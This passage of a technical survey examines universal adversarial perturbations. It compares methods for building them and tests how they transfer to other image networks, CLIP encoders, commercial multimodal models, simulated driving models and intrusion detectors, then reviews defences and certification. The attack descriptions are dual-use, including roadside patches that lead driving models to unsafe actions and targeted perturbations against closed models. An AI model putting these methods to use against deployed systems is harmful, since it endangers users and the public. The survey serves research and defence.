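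| Fooling rate without natural images | AlexNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cos-UAP with artificial images (2021) | 91.1% | 87.6% | 89.5% | 86.8% | 65.4% | 84.1% |
| IntriUAP (2025) | 94.0% | 60.4% | 93.4% | 92.3% | 65.5% | 81.1% |

IntriUAP did better on four networks, though only by a tenth of a point on ResNet-152. On GoogLeNet it was 27 points worse, so its average was lower. It did best on AlexNet and the VGG networks, where layers follow one another in a single sequence. The parallel branches in GoogLeNet and the connections that skip layers in ResNet-152 may make a good compromise harder to find.

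IntriUAP can work with only part of the network. Yan and Tian report that the success rate falls by only 4% when the attacker has half of the linear layers. In their detailed results, the drop is about four points for AlexNet and GoogLeNet, but 14 for VGG-19 and 26 for VGG-16. With three quarters of the layers, it is at most two points on all four networks.

Lee and colleagues also work without training data, using what they call pseudo-semantic priors. They tested each part of their method on several networks and reported consistent trends.

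### Searching without gradients

An attacker who sees only a network's outputs can't compute its gradients directly. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (Wang, Khosravy and colleagues, 2026) uses a genetic algorithm instead. The algorithm keeps 50 candidate perturbations and scores each by how many of 64 images the network misclassifies, with a penalty for size. It then mixes the better candidates, changes some entries at random, and repeats.

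After 64 rounds, the perturbation reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy from 69.8% to 40.6%. An earlier version of the method took 1,408 rounds to reach 44.6%, with a much more visible perturbation. But 64 rounds with 50 candidates and 64 images still require about 205,000 predictions, and the researchers call the approach computationally intensive. The attack is also weaker than the gradient method of Shafahi and colleagues, which reduced accuracy to 19.8%.

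The search may have done more to shrink the perturbation than to strengthen it. In an illustrated run on a batch of 64 images, the network misclassified 51.6% in the first round, when the candidates were still mostly random, and 54.7% in the last, a difference of two images. The perturbation's Euclidean norm fell from about 110 to about 40 on the researchers' scale. Wang and colleagues conclude that their method outperforms existing universal attacks, but they compare it numerically only with the earlier evolutionary version.

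### Which method is fastest?

The times in this table were measured on different machines with different stopping rules, so they give only a rough idea of scale. The averages cover AlexNet, GoogLeNet, VGG-16, VGG-19 and ResNet-152, except that the 2017 average uses CaffeNet, a close relative, instead of AlexNet.

| Method | Pictures needed | Access to the network | Reported cost | Average fooling rate |
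|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 algorithm | 10,000 | gradients | hours | 82.5% |
| Singular vectors (2017) | 64 | Jacobian of one layer | about 1 minute | 52% on VGG-16, 60% on VGG-19 |
| Mini-batch gradient (2018) | 5,000 to 10,000 | gradients | 8 to 16 minutes with 5,000 | 92.8%, or 95.2% with momentum |
| DF-UAP (2020) | ImageNet photographs | gradients | 1,000 steps | 92.9% |
| Cos-UAP (2021) | ImageNet photographs, no labels | gradients | about 1 minute | 94.2% |
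| AT-UAP (2022) | ImageNet photographs | gradients | not given here | 94.9% |
| SGA with momentum (2023) | 10,000 | gradients | 2 to 4 times the gradients of the 2018 method | 95.9% |
| IntriUAP (2025) | none | weights of the linear layers | not given here | 81.1% |
| Genetic algorithm (2026) | batches of 64 | outputs only | about 205,000 predictions | reports accuracy only |

Cos-UAP has the best reported combination of speed and strength for an attacker who has the network and a few thousand images. The mini-batch gradient method with momentum would probably be about as fast on the same machine, since it also needs only one gradient per image at each step. The singular-vector method is useful mainly when images are scarce, although SGA did better on VGG-16 with 500 images, at 89.8%.

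The 2017 algorithm's average fooling rate of 82.5% is no longer competitive, nor are Fast-UAP's rates on the VGG networks. The largest improvement came by 2018, from replacing the DeepFool loop with mini-batch gradients. Later methods have added about three percentage points, mostly through momentum. The five networks date from 2012 to 2015, and fooling rates on them are now so close to 100% that it is hard to tell new white-box methods apart.

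## Do universal perturbations carry over to other models and other kinds of system?

A universal perturbation built on one ImageNet network usually fools other ImageNet networks too, though on fewer images. In 2025 and 2026, researchers published perturbations that carry over between image-text models, and others that work on driving models and network intrusion detectors. These studies differ in how large the perturbation can be and what access the attacker has to the model, so their success rates aren't directly comparable.

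### From one ImageNet network to another

In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues built one perturbation for each of six networks, under the maximum-norm cap of 10, and tested each perturbation on all six. Each row of this table gives the fooling rates of one perturbation. The last column gives its average rate on the five networks it wasn't built on.

| Built on | VGG-19 | VGG-16 | CaffeNet | VGG-F | ResNet-152 | GoogLeNet | Average on the others |
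|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 77.8% | 73.5% | 57.2% | 64.0% | 58.0% | 53.6% | 61.3% |
| VGG-16 | 73.1% | 78.3% | 55.8% | 63.4% | 63.4% | 56.5% | 62.4% |
| CaffeNet | 39.9% | 39.9% | 93.3% | 74.0% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 49.9% |
| VGG-F | 42.1% | 42.1% | 71.8% | 93.7% | 47.4% | 48.4% | 50.4% |
| ResNet-152 | 45.5% | 47.0% | 46.3% | 46.3% | 84.0% | 50.5% | 47.1% |
| GoogLeNet | 39.8% | 39.2% | 43.8% | 46.2% | 45.5% | 78.9% | 42.9% |

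The VGG-19 perturbation fooled every other network on at least 53% of images, while the GoogLeNet perturbation fooled the others on only 39% to 46%. Transfer was strongest between similar networks. The VGG-16 and VGG-19 perturbations each fooled the other network on about 73% of images, as did those for the two eight-layer networks, VGG-F and CaffeNet. Without these four results, the average black-box fooling rate falls from 52% to 49%.

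A high white-box rate doesn't predict good transfer. Of the six networks, VGG-19 has the lowest white-box rate, but its perturbation has the second-highest average rate on the other networks. VGG-F has the highest white-box rate, but its perturbation transfers much less well. A perturbation for an easily fooled network may rely more on weaknesses specific to that network.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues conclude that adding the VGG-19 perturbation to a new image is likely to fool an unknown network. But the networks they tested are unknown only in their architecture, since all six classify ImageNet photographs into the same 1,000 labels. The same limit applies to Dai and Shu's tests, in which Fast-UAP raised the average black-box rate by 9.4 points.

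### Do networks share curved directions?

The curved-boundary theorem suggests why universal perturbations transfer between networks. If the decision boundaries of two networks curve in the same directions around images, a vector along those directions can fool both. To look for shared directions, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed the subspace of most curved directions for each of two networks and measured the principal angles between the subspaces.

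The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each later angle is the smallest such angle between vectors perpendicular to all those already chosen. If the columns of A and the columns of B form orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the cosines of the principal angles are the singular values of AᵀB.

For example, take the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) and the plane spanned by (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). The cosines are 1 and 0.6. The planes share one direction, and their remaining directions are 53 degrees apart.

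The researchers found very small first principal angles for LeNet and another small network, Network in Network (NiN). They also plotted the angles between random subspaces, a necessary check because large subspaces overlap somewhat by chance. Two random 100-dimensional subspaces of the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images would typically have a largest cosine of about 0.35.

For ImageNet, VGG-16's boundary bent round the image in most of the examples when cross-sections were drawn along a fixed direction from CaffeNet's curved subspace, unlike along random directions. This evidence is weaker because it comes from a few cross-sections for one pair of networks. CaffeNet's universal perturbation also fooled VGG-16 on only 39.9% of images, one of the lowest rates in the table.

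The VGG-16 perturbation fooled VGG-F on 63.4% of images, whereas the VGG-F perturbation fooled VGG-16 on 42.1%. Shared directions therefore can't be the whole explanation for transfer, because the principal angles are the same whichever network comes first. VGG-F's boundaries may lie closer to the images, or the VGG-16 perturbation may lie more fully in the directions that the two networks share.

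The feature explanation also predicts transfer if networks trained on the same photographs learn to respond to similar patterns. Measuring the principal angles for all 15 pairs of networks in the table would show whether pairs with more overlap have higher fooling rates. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared only a few networks and didn't relate the angles to the fooling rates.

### Image-text models and vision transformers

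Many models that answer questions about pictures use an image encoder trained with CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). CLIP trains an image encoder and a text encoder together, so that a picture and its caption produce similar vectors, called embeddings. A perturbation that disrupts these image encoders may therefore affect all the models that use them.

Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, built a single perturbation to work across many CLIP encoders. It lowers the cosine similarity between the embeddings of x and x + v, as Cos-UAP does between a classifier's scores for the two. They capped the perturbation's maximum norm at 12/255, slightly above the usual 10/255, and used images from ImageNet.

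The researchers computed v on pools of 16, 32 or 64 encoders and used only some of them at each step, favouring those that v fooled least. Half of the smallest pool were vision transformers, which process a picture as a sequence of patches, and half were convolutional networks. A v that fools encoders across the whole pool therefore can't depend on a weakness found in only one architecture.

In black-box tests on models outside the pool, the same v worked across datasets, encoders and tasks, including classification, captioning and answering questions about pictures. It transferred better as the pool grew. Huang and colleagues also found that their rule for choosing encoders wasn't the main reason for the method's success. The variety of encoders probably matters more, since a v that fools many encoders can't depend on the quirks of any one.

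Lu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Universal Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Target-View Routed Meta Optimization*, set a harder goal. They wanted one perturbation to make commercial image-text models describe any picture as if it were a chosen target picture, such as one of a cat. They had no access to those models' internals, so they computed v on openly available image encoders. They capped v at 16/255, 60% above the usual limit.

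A targeted attack of this kind has to be judged by what the model writes, so the researchers compared its response to the perturbed picture with its response to the target, for instance by asking a language model to rate how similar the two captions were. On pictures not used to build v, their method beat the strongest earlier universal attack by 23.7 percentage points on GPT-4o and 19.9 on Gemini 2.0. The improvement is large, but these figures don't give the attack's overall success rate.

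Lu and colleagues also found signs that perturbations for different targets have something in common. When they started from a perturbation learned across many targets, 50 steps matched or beat 300 steps from scratch. This resembles the shared structure behind untargeted perturbations, although a good starting point could also help just by making the search more stable.

*LAMP* (2026) attacks models that take several pictures at once, where earlier methods fail if the attacker perturbs only some of them. Its perturbation is designed to affect how the model processes the text and pictures that follow, so that a few altered pictures can still change the answer. *Hierarchical Refinement of Universal Multimodal Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that transfer remains limited in some situations, particularly when the perturbation has to be small. The other attacks may therefore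 succeed partly because they allow perturbations of up to 12/255 or 16/255.

### Driving models

Attacks on driving models come in two forms that need different kinds of access. An additive perturbation slightly changes every pixel of the camera image, so the attacker has to alter the image after it is captured. A patch is a visible pattern on an object in the scene, such as a billboard. It covers a small area but can change the pixels there by any amount, so the norm caps used for additive perturbations don't apply.

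Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026), in *UniAda*, tested additive perturbations on three networks that turn camera images directly into steering and acceleration. They had full access to the networks and capped the perturbations' maximum norm at 2 for simulated video and 5 for real video, on the 0–255 scale. Since these networks output numbers instead of labels, they measured how far v moved the output in a chosen direction.

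| Network | Video | Cap | Average steering change | Average speed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CILRS | simulated | 2 | 29.2° | 22.3 km/h |
| CILR | simulated | 2 | 25.6° | 19.6 km/h |
| MotionTransformer | real | 5 | 3.5° | 11.0 km/h |

The perturbation v had a large effect on the first two networks, even though its cap was one fifth of the usual size. On CILRS, it changed the steering by more than 3.5 degrees in 96.3% of frames. It was much less effective on MotionTransformer, possibly because that network also uses optical flow (a record of how the picture moves between frames), which the researchers left unchanged.

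"Universal" has a narrower meaning in this study. The researchers built a separate v for each of 14 short clips and tested it on the 15 to 66 frames of that same clip. A v that works on 40 nearly identical views of one street may not work on another street. The tests also used recorded video, so a wrong steering command didn't change the frames that followed.

*Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) tested visible patches on three driving models that combine an image encoder with a language model. The researchers placed a patch of 512 by 512 pixels on a bus shelter near a crosswalk, or one of 1,024 by 512 on a motorway billboard. When the car had to decide whether to brake for a pedestrian, the bus-shelter patch covered about 5% to 7% of the image's width. The researchers optimised each patch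 using only the model's responses to about 6,000 queries.

This table gives the share of frames in the crosswalk test in which the model recommended the unsafe action:

| Patch built for | Dolphins | OmniDrive | LeapVAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |
| All three models | 64.3% | 69.8% | 63.5% |

The patches succeeded in 58% to 72% of frames at the crosswalk and 62% to 74% on the motorway when used on models they weren't built for. The patch optimised for all three models together did slightly worse on each of them than the patch built for LeapVAD. Including more models in the search therefore gave no advantage here, unlike in the CLIP experiments, though three is a very small pool.

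The results of Fernandez and colleagues don't support their claim that transfer is strongest between Dolphins and LeapVAD because the two have similar image encoders. After one transfer rate is corrected, OmniDrive and LeapVAD have the strongest transfer in both directions combined, despite their different encoders. The paper defines the transfer rate as a patch's success on another model divided by its success on the model it was made for. For LeapVAD's patch on OmniDrive, that gives 72.1/71.7, or 1.01, but the paper lists 0.85, which comes from dividing by the success of OmniDrive's own patch.

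The samples are also too small to rank the pairs reliably. Each figure for a patch built for a single model comes from five drives of 8 to 12 frames each, so the random error is around six points even if we treat the frames as independent. The researchers compared drives past a patch with drives that had no patch, but not with drives past an ordinary advertisement, which would show how much of the effect comes from the optimised pattern rather than from any large, unfamiliar picture beside the road.

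Neither driving study establishes that a universal pattern would work on a real road, because all of these drives took place in the CARLA simulator. The researchers restricted the patches to printable colours and varied their brightness, contrast and position during the search, but they didn't test a printed patch. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues perturbed photographs from a mobile phone, but they added v to the image files.

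### When inputs must obey rules

Each pixel in a picture can change independently, but many other kinds of data have values that depend on one another. For example, a record of network traffic may list the number of packets, their total size and their average size. If the number of packets changes, the total or average size must change too, or the record will be inconsistent.

This is a problem for universal perturbations because the same change can have different consequences for different inputs. Suppose two connections each carry 50,000 bytes, one in 100 packets and the other in 50, so their average packet sizes are 500 and 1,000 bytes. Adding 25 packets but no bytes lowers the first average by 100, to 400, and the second by 333, to 667. A fixed vector that makes this change can't give the right average for both connections.

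Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel and Practical Universal Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, solve this by using the same perturbation for every traffic record in only five of the 76 features: the duration and the numbers and total sizes of packets in each direction. These five can change freely within their valid ranges. They recalculate eight other features, such as averages and rates, for each record and leave the remaining 63 unchanged.

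Universal perturbations can make an intrusion detector label attacks as harmless. In one test, the detector had 99.78% accuracy, and the attacker had full access to the network and changed each feature by at most 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as 10/255. A version of the 2017 algorithm that used a one-step gradient attack instead of DeepFool raised the share of missed attacks to about 40%. A version with a different loss raised it to about 90%.

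The stronger version maximises the correlation between the network's responses to v alone and to x + v, which is the main measure used in the feature explanation. Using FG-UAP's loss instead reached only about 45%. On ImageNet networks, directly optimising for the perturbation to dominate had been less effective than Cos-UAP, so the best loss seems to depend on the data and the network.

The two per-input attacks in the comparison also levelled off at about 40%, but this doesn't mean that universal perturbations are inherently stronger. An ideal per-input attack could use v for every record, so it would do at least as well as v. The two tested here must have been far from ideal. The rules had weakened them considerably, more than halving the iterative one's performance.

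The detector was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, but in practice it's close to an ordinary classifier. It received a reward for the right label, and the training gave almost no weight to later rewards. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about systems whose decisions affect their later inputs. The experiment also changed records of traffic, not the traffic itself, so it doesn't show that an attack altered in this way would still work.

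Nishad, Mukhoty and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Adversarial Perturbation*, keep v fixed in every feature and search for one that breaks as few rules as possible. They write the rules as inequalities, g(x + v) ≤ b, and count an input as a success only if it obeys all of them and the classifier gets it wrong:

success rate = share of inputs with g(x + v) ≤ b and a wrong label

Their method, CAPX, adds a penalty to the objective for each broken rule and each input on which v fails to fool the classifier, and raises these penalties during the search. The researchers had full access to the classifiers and capped the perturbations' Euclidean norm at 0.4. They built each v from up to 400 examples of one class and tested it on 3,000 new ones. The last column shows results for a variant that computes a separate perturbation for each input.

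| Data | 2017 algorithm | CAPX | Per-input variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applications | 0.0% | 2.9% | 56.6% |
| Network traffic | 4.4% | 58.3% | 94.4% |
| Traffic from medical devices | 0.0% | 75.4% | 97.4% |
| Water treatment plant | 0.0% | 49.6% | 90.4% |
| Water distribution plant | 0.0% | 12.2% | 28.8% |

The 2017 algorithm almost always failed, but this doesn't show that the classifiers resisted it, because a perturbation that fooled them on every input while breaking a rule would also score zero. The comparison with the per-input variant is more informative. On loan applications, more than half of the inputs had a perturbation that fooled the classifier and obeyed the rules, but a single vector worked on fewer than 3%. On medical-device traffic, requiring a single vector lowered the success rate by only 22 points.

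The rules also vary in strictness. For the water plants, Nishad and colleagues used a linear relation learned from normal sensor readings instead of the known physics, and allowed some deviation from it. An input can satisfy that relation and still be physically impossible, so the 49.6% for the water treatment plant may overstate what an attacker could do there.

CAPX was at least 45 times faster than the quickest competing method on every dataset. The researchers argue that the 2017 algorithm is unstable because the gradients for different inputs often conflict. Dai and Shu make a similar argument for images. CAPX combines all the inputs in one objective instead of handling them one at a time, as the mini-batch gradient methods do.

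### What these studies leave untested on current large models

The commercial models named by Lu and colleagues are GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and Claude 4.5. Newer models have since replaced them, and none of these studies tests whether the same perturbations work on the newer ones. These may use different image encoders, which could weaken transfer from open CLIP encoders, but they could remain vulnerable if their encoders learned similar features from similar pictures.

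The geometric explanation is also untested at this scale. The principal angles were measured on LeNet and NiN, which are very small by current standards, and the studies of image-text models measure how well perturbations transfer without comparing the encoders' curved subspaces. These subspaces could be compared, at least approximately, for open encoders, which would show whether encoders that share more curved directions also share more universal perturbations.

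These studies also don't test models that use software tools to take actions based on images. Huang and colleagues' tasks end with a label, a caption or an answer, and Fernandez and colleagues scored driving models on their recommendations. A wrong description might lead a tool-using model to take a wrong action, or the model might detect the error when it checks the image against other information.

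## Can a model be made robust to universal perturbations?

Training can make a network much harder to fool with a universal perturbation, but only if the perturbation keeps changing as the network learns. A network that has learned to resist one fixed perturbation v usually remains vulnerable to others. Faster generation therefore matters more to defenders, who have to regenerate v throughout training, than to attackers, who can compute it once and reuse it.

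### Fine-tuning on a fixed pool

In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried the simplest defence. They computed ten universal perturbations for VGG-F, then trained the network for five more epochs (passes through the training set), adding one of the ten, chosen at random, to each of half the training pictures. When they ran their algorithm again on the fine-tuned network, the fooling rate had fallen from 93.7% to 76.2%. They repeated the procedure with ten new perturbations, and the rate rose to 80.0%. Further rounds brought no improvement on 76.2%.

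The way the researchers scaled v may have weakened the training. For each picture, they used the smallest multiple of v that fooled the network, because adding v at a fixed size led to more overfitting. The network therefore trained mostly on pictures just across a decision boundary, while the final test used v at full size.

In their later analysis, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attribute the failure to the diversity of universal perturbations. Ten vectors span at most ten dimensions, so a network that learns to resist all of them can still be fooled by many other directions in the shared curved subspace. They suggest suppressing the whole subspace during training, but they don't test this.

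A pool of perturbations is also slow to generate. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* reports that an open-source version of the 2017 algorithm takes more than 40 minutes per perturbation, so a pool of ten would take nearly seven hours.

### Updating the network and the perturbation together

The alternative is to train the network against the worst v for its current weights w:

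minimise over w: max over ‖v‖ ≤ ξ of (1/N) Σ loss(w, xᵢ + v)

The inner maximum is hard to compute during training because the worst v changes whenever the weights do. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that if building v takes n gradient steps, rebuilding it before every weight update makes training about n + 1 times slower. With 1,000 steps, training that normally takes an hour would take about six weeks.

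Universal adversarial training, by Shafahi and colleagues, avoids this by keeping a single v and improving it a little at a time:

1. Take a mini-batch of pictures and add the current v to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the average loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights to lower the loss.
3. Compute the gradient with respect to v, and move every entry of v by the full cap in the direction that raises the loss.
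4. Clip v to the cap, and go on to the next mini-batch.

Steps 2 and 3 each need a backward pass through the network, so training takes about twice as long as usual. The faster variant gets both gradients from the same backward pass and updates w and v simultaneously. This adds almost no computation to ordinary training, but the update to v is based on the old weights.

Shafahi and colleagues tested the defended networks by computing new universal perturbations for them, with a maximum norm of 8 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet. The attacker therefore knew the defended network, not just the original one.

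| Data and network | Training | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| | per-image adversarial, seven steps | 87.3% | 86.1% |
| | universal adversarial | 93.5% | 91.8% |
| | universal, low-cost | 93.5% | 86.1% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | ordinary | 56.4% | 3.9% |
| | universal adversarial | 49.5% | 42.0% |
| | universal, low-cost | 48.4% | 28.3% |

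On CIFAR-10, universal training nearly removed the vulnerability and reduced clean accuracy by 1.7 points. Per-image adversarial training, which computes a separate perturbation for each image, was less effective here, reduced clean accuracy by 8 points and took about four times as much computation.

AlexNet paid more for its protection. Its clean accuracy fell by 6.9 points, so the defence is worthwhile only if attacks are common enough. If a share p of all pictures carries v, the defended network makes fewer mistakes overall when 38.1p exceeds 6.9(1 − p), which means when p is above about 15%. For the CIFAR-10 network, the threshold is only 2%. (This counts every mistake equally, although a mistake that an attacker causes on purpose may do more harm.)

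The variant that uses less computation also fell further behind the full method on ImageNet, where its accuracy under attack was 14 points lower. A ResNet-101 did better than AlexNet, with 74.4% accuracy under attack after universal training, compared with 7.2% after ordinary training.

A model that resists universal perturbations can still be vulnerable to per-image ones. The CIFAR-10 network trained against universal perturbations classified only 17.2% of images correctly when the attacker computed a separate perturbation for each.

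### Sharing a perturbation among a few pictures

Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, reasonably doubt that a single v with small updates can keep up with changes in the network's weights. But the updates in universal adversarial training aren't small, since with a cap of 8, an entry of v can go from 8 to −8 in two mini-batches. The accuracy against newly computed perturbations also suggests that v kept up well enough on CIFAR-10.

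Their own method computes new perturbations for every mini-batch. It divides the batch into groups of s pictures and finds one perturbation per group by repeated gradient steps, so a batch of 128 pictures with s = 64 needs two perturbations. The network then trains on the perturbed pictures.

The group size connects per-image and universal attacks. Let R(s) be the network's average loss when an ideal attacker chooses one perturbation for each group of s pictures. If the groups are nested, so that each larger group combines two smaller ones, then

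R(1) ≥ R(2) ≥ R(4) ≥ … ≥ R(universal)

An attacker who can choose a separate perturbation for each small group of images could still choose the same one for all of them, so the extra freedom never lowers the loss. Per-image adversarial training uses groups of one image (s = 1) and protects against a much stronger attacker than necessary. Larger groups come closer to the universal attack with the same computation per batch. In practice the attacker is not ideal, so the inequalities hold only approximately.

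Mummadi and colleagues measured robustness as the maximum norm of the smallest universal perturbation they could find that made the network misclassify 75% of pictures. They recomputed the perturbation for each defended network, so their attacker also knew the defence.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Norm needed for 75% errors |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 93.3% | 14.9 |
| CIFAR-10, shared training, mild | 93.4% | 22.7 |
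| CIFAR-10, shared training, strong | 89.9% | 44.1 |
| 200 ImageNet labels, undefended | 77.6% | 8.4 |
| 200 ImageNet labels, shared training, mild | 77.4% | 14.9 |
| 200 ImageNet labels, shared training, strong | 72.7% | 25.6 |

The mild versions gained robustness with almost no loss of accuracy. This counts against the strongest reading of Jetley and colleagues' argument, that any gain in robustness must reduce accuracy. Stronger versions did lose accuracy.

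On the ImageNet subset, the advantage of shared over per-image adversarial training varied with clean accuracy. At about 75%, the two methods did about equally well. A per-image version with 74.8% accuracy needed a norm of 20.2, and a shared version with 75.2% needed 19.7. Between 67% and 74%, shared training did better. For example, a shared version with 72.7% accuracy needed a norm of 25.6, while a per-image version with 71.8% needed 23.9. But the measurements are noisy. In one series, the norm needed fell from 17.4 to 12.7 when the researchers trained against stronger perturbations, so differences of a few units may mean nothing.

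The gap was wider in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel of a street scene. The attacker wanted the network to output the segmentation of an unrelated scene. A universal perturbation needed a norm of about 20 to achieve this on the undefended network, 63 after per-image training and 112 after shared training. The order was reversed for per-image perturbations, which needed norms of 11 after per-image training and 5.9 after shared training.

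Mummadi and colleagues explain this by saying that a per-image perturbation can erase edges the attacker knows are there, while a universal one can only add patterns, because the attacker doesn't know the image in advance. Shared training mainly teaches the network to ignore added patterns. This fits the feature explanation, in which v works through a pattern of its own.

Shared training uses four or five gradient steps per batch, so it should take about five or six times as long as ordinary training. The survey by Zhang and colleagues gives a figure of 20 times, which is hard to reconcile with these settings. By either estimate, shared training is slower than universal adversarial training. None of these studies compares the two under the same attack, so it's unclear whether the extra computation makes the network more robust.

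### Would Fast-UAP help?

Mummadi and colleagues also timed two defences that build perturbations with the 2017 algorithm. On CIFAR-10, shared training took 189 seconds per epoch. The fixed-pool defence, repeated with ten new perturbations every five epochs, took 3,118 seconds, and a defence that adds one new perturbation to a growing pool at the start of each epoch took 3,840 seconds. Both defences gave worse combinations of accuracy and robustness than shared training.

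The largest speed-up Dai and Shu report for Fast-UAP is 3.4 times. If it applied to the whole running time of these two defences, they would take about 920 and 1,130 seconds per epoch, still five to six times as long as shared training.

Rebuilding v after every weight update would take far too long. AlexNet's training ran for 90 epochs in batches of 256, or about 420,000 updates. Fast-UAP takes 1,500 seconds to reach a 60% fooling rate on DenseNet-121, and at that speed the perturbations alone would take 20 years. Rebuilding v once per epoch would take less than two days, but v would then stay fixed for about 4,700 updates, and the growing-pool defence shows disappointing results with one new perturbation per epoch.

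A defender could instead keep v between batches and let Fast-UAP add to it, as universal adversarial training does with gradient steps. Two features of the algorithm make it poorly suited to this:

- It skips pictures that v already fools. A robust network leaves few pictures to skip, so the better the defence works, the more often the algorithm has to run its slow per-image search.
- It prefers steps that point the same way as v. Once the network has learned to resist that direction, training needs an attack that quickly finds a different one.

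Fast-UAP could still help test a finished network alongside the gradient attack, since a defence should withstand more than one kind of attack. The gradient attack was stronger than the 2017 algorithm against Shafahi and colleagues' hardened CIFAR-10 network, which was 91.8% accurate under the gradient attack and 93.3% accurate under the 2017 algorithm. Nobody has reported the same test with Fast-UAP.

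### Cleaning, detecting and repairing

Other defences leave the classifier alone and inspect or alter its input. Akhtar, Liu and Mian (2018) put a rectifying network in front of the classifier to remove the perturbation, along with a detector for perturbed pictures. Ruan and Dai (2018) add extra classifiers to detect perturbed pictures and reject them. (This is Jiazhu Dai, who later developed Fast-UAP with Shu.)

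Mummadi and colleagues object that these additions slow down every prediction and that both methods rely on the attacker not knowing about them. An attacker who does can treat the cleaner and the classifier as one network and compute v for the combination. Shafahi and colleagues note that such attacks easily defeat cleaning methods when a separate perturbation is computed for each image.

Tests in a related field, defences against visible patches, support the objection. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) finds that adaptive attacks, designed with full knowledge of the defence, can get past many of these defences. Defences that use complex or random models held up better, partly because the attacker had trouble optimising through them. A better way of estimating the gradients could therefore remove this protection.

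Democratic Training, the 2025 method that retrains a network on low-entropy pictures, is meant for people who receive a finished network from someone else. It needs at most 5% of the training data and took 19 minutes on average. Sun and colleagues compared it with several alternatives against targeted perturbations:

| Defence | Targeted success | Accuracy under attack | Change in clean accuracy |
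|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic Training | 2.8% | 69.3% | −2 points |
| Fine-tuning on ten known perturbations | 22.3% | 47.6% | 0 |
| Selective feature regeneration, which adds layers to repair features | 1.1% | 46.8% | −2.2 points |
| TRADES, a form of per-image adversarial training | 2.2% | 81.6% | −11.0 points |
| DensePure, which cleans the input several times and takes a vote | 1.0% | 80.2% | −12.1 points |

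Democratic Training kept most of the clean accuracy, but TRADES and DensePure gave higher accuracy under attack. Selective feature regeneration needs 25 universal perturbations for training, which would take about 17 hours to generate with the 2017 algorithm, at 40 minutes each. A faster generator would directly help this kind of defence, because the defence needs the perturbations only once.

The 2.8% comes from perturbations computed before the repair. When Sun and colleagues computed new ones for six of the repaired networks, targeted success averaged 23.6%, ranging from 5.8% on GoogLeNet to 40.9% on a ShuffleNet. This average is about eight times the earlier 2.8%, though they call it very low. Accuracy under the new attack averaged 48.6%, compared with about 79% on clean pictures, so many pictures got a wrong label other than the one the attacker chose. The repair makes the attack harder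 but doesn't stop it, and the alternatives in the table could also look weaker against recomputed perturbations.

### Guarantees

All these results depend on the attacks the researchers tried, and a stronger attack could lower them. A certified defence instead proves a limit on the damage any perturbation under the cap can do.

The earlier cat-and-dog classifier, with f = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 300, shows how such a proof can work. Picture A is at (60, 40). If each pixel value can change by at most 5, x₁ lies between 55 and 65 and x₂ between 35 and 45, so f lies between 5 and 75. It stays positive, which proves that the classifier still labels A a cat. Interval bound propagation repeats this calculation through every layer of a network. The calculated ranges usually become wider than the true ranges, so a failed proof doesn't mean that an attack exists.

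Per-image proofs also underestimate robustness to universal perturbations. With a cap of 8, f can change by up to 56. Picture A has f = 40 and picture C has f = −50, so an attacker can change either label, and a per-image method certifies neither. But no single v can change both labels, because that would require lowering f for A and raising it for C. At least one of the two pictures therefore always keeps its label.

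*Towards Robustness Certification Against Universal Perturbations* (Zeng, Shi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first certification method that uses this constraint. The method replaces the network's nonlinear parts with linear bounds, then uses mixed integer programming to find how many pictures a single perturbation could affect.

Xu and Singh (2024), in *Cross-Input Certified Training for Universal Perturbations*, train networks to make such proofs easier. Their method, CITRUS, computes a perturbation for each picture in a batch and adds it to all the other pictures. It draws a small box around each perturbed picture, calculates the worst loss that interval bounds allow within the box, and trains the network to lower the total of these losses. CITRUS leaves out each picture's own perturbation because a perturbation matters here only if it harms at least two pictures. Including those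 perturbations reduced clean accuracy from 63.1% to 50.2% and raised certified accuracy by only 0.2 points.

These are the results on CIFAR-10 with a cap of 8/255:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial training | 94.3% | 0.9% |
| SABR, certified training for per-image attacks | 52.4% | 41.6% |
| CITRUS | 63.1% | 39.9% |

CITRUS's clean accuracy was nearly 11 points higher than SABR's, but it certified slightly fewer images. With a smaller cap of 2/255, it did better on both measures, with 83.5% clean and 67.0% certified accuracy.

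Universal adversarial training is certified at only 0.9%, although its accuracy under attack is over 91%. Both figures can be true because a certificate gives a lower limit on robust accuracy and an attack gives an upper one. Xu and Singh also allow a stronger attacker. They certify sets of five pictures at a time, so the attacker may choose a new v for every five, whereas Shafahi and colleagues used one v for the whole test set. A perturbation tailored to five pictures is closer to a per-image attack, against which universal training gives little protection.

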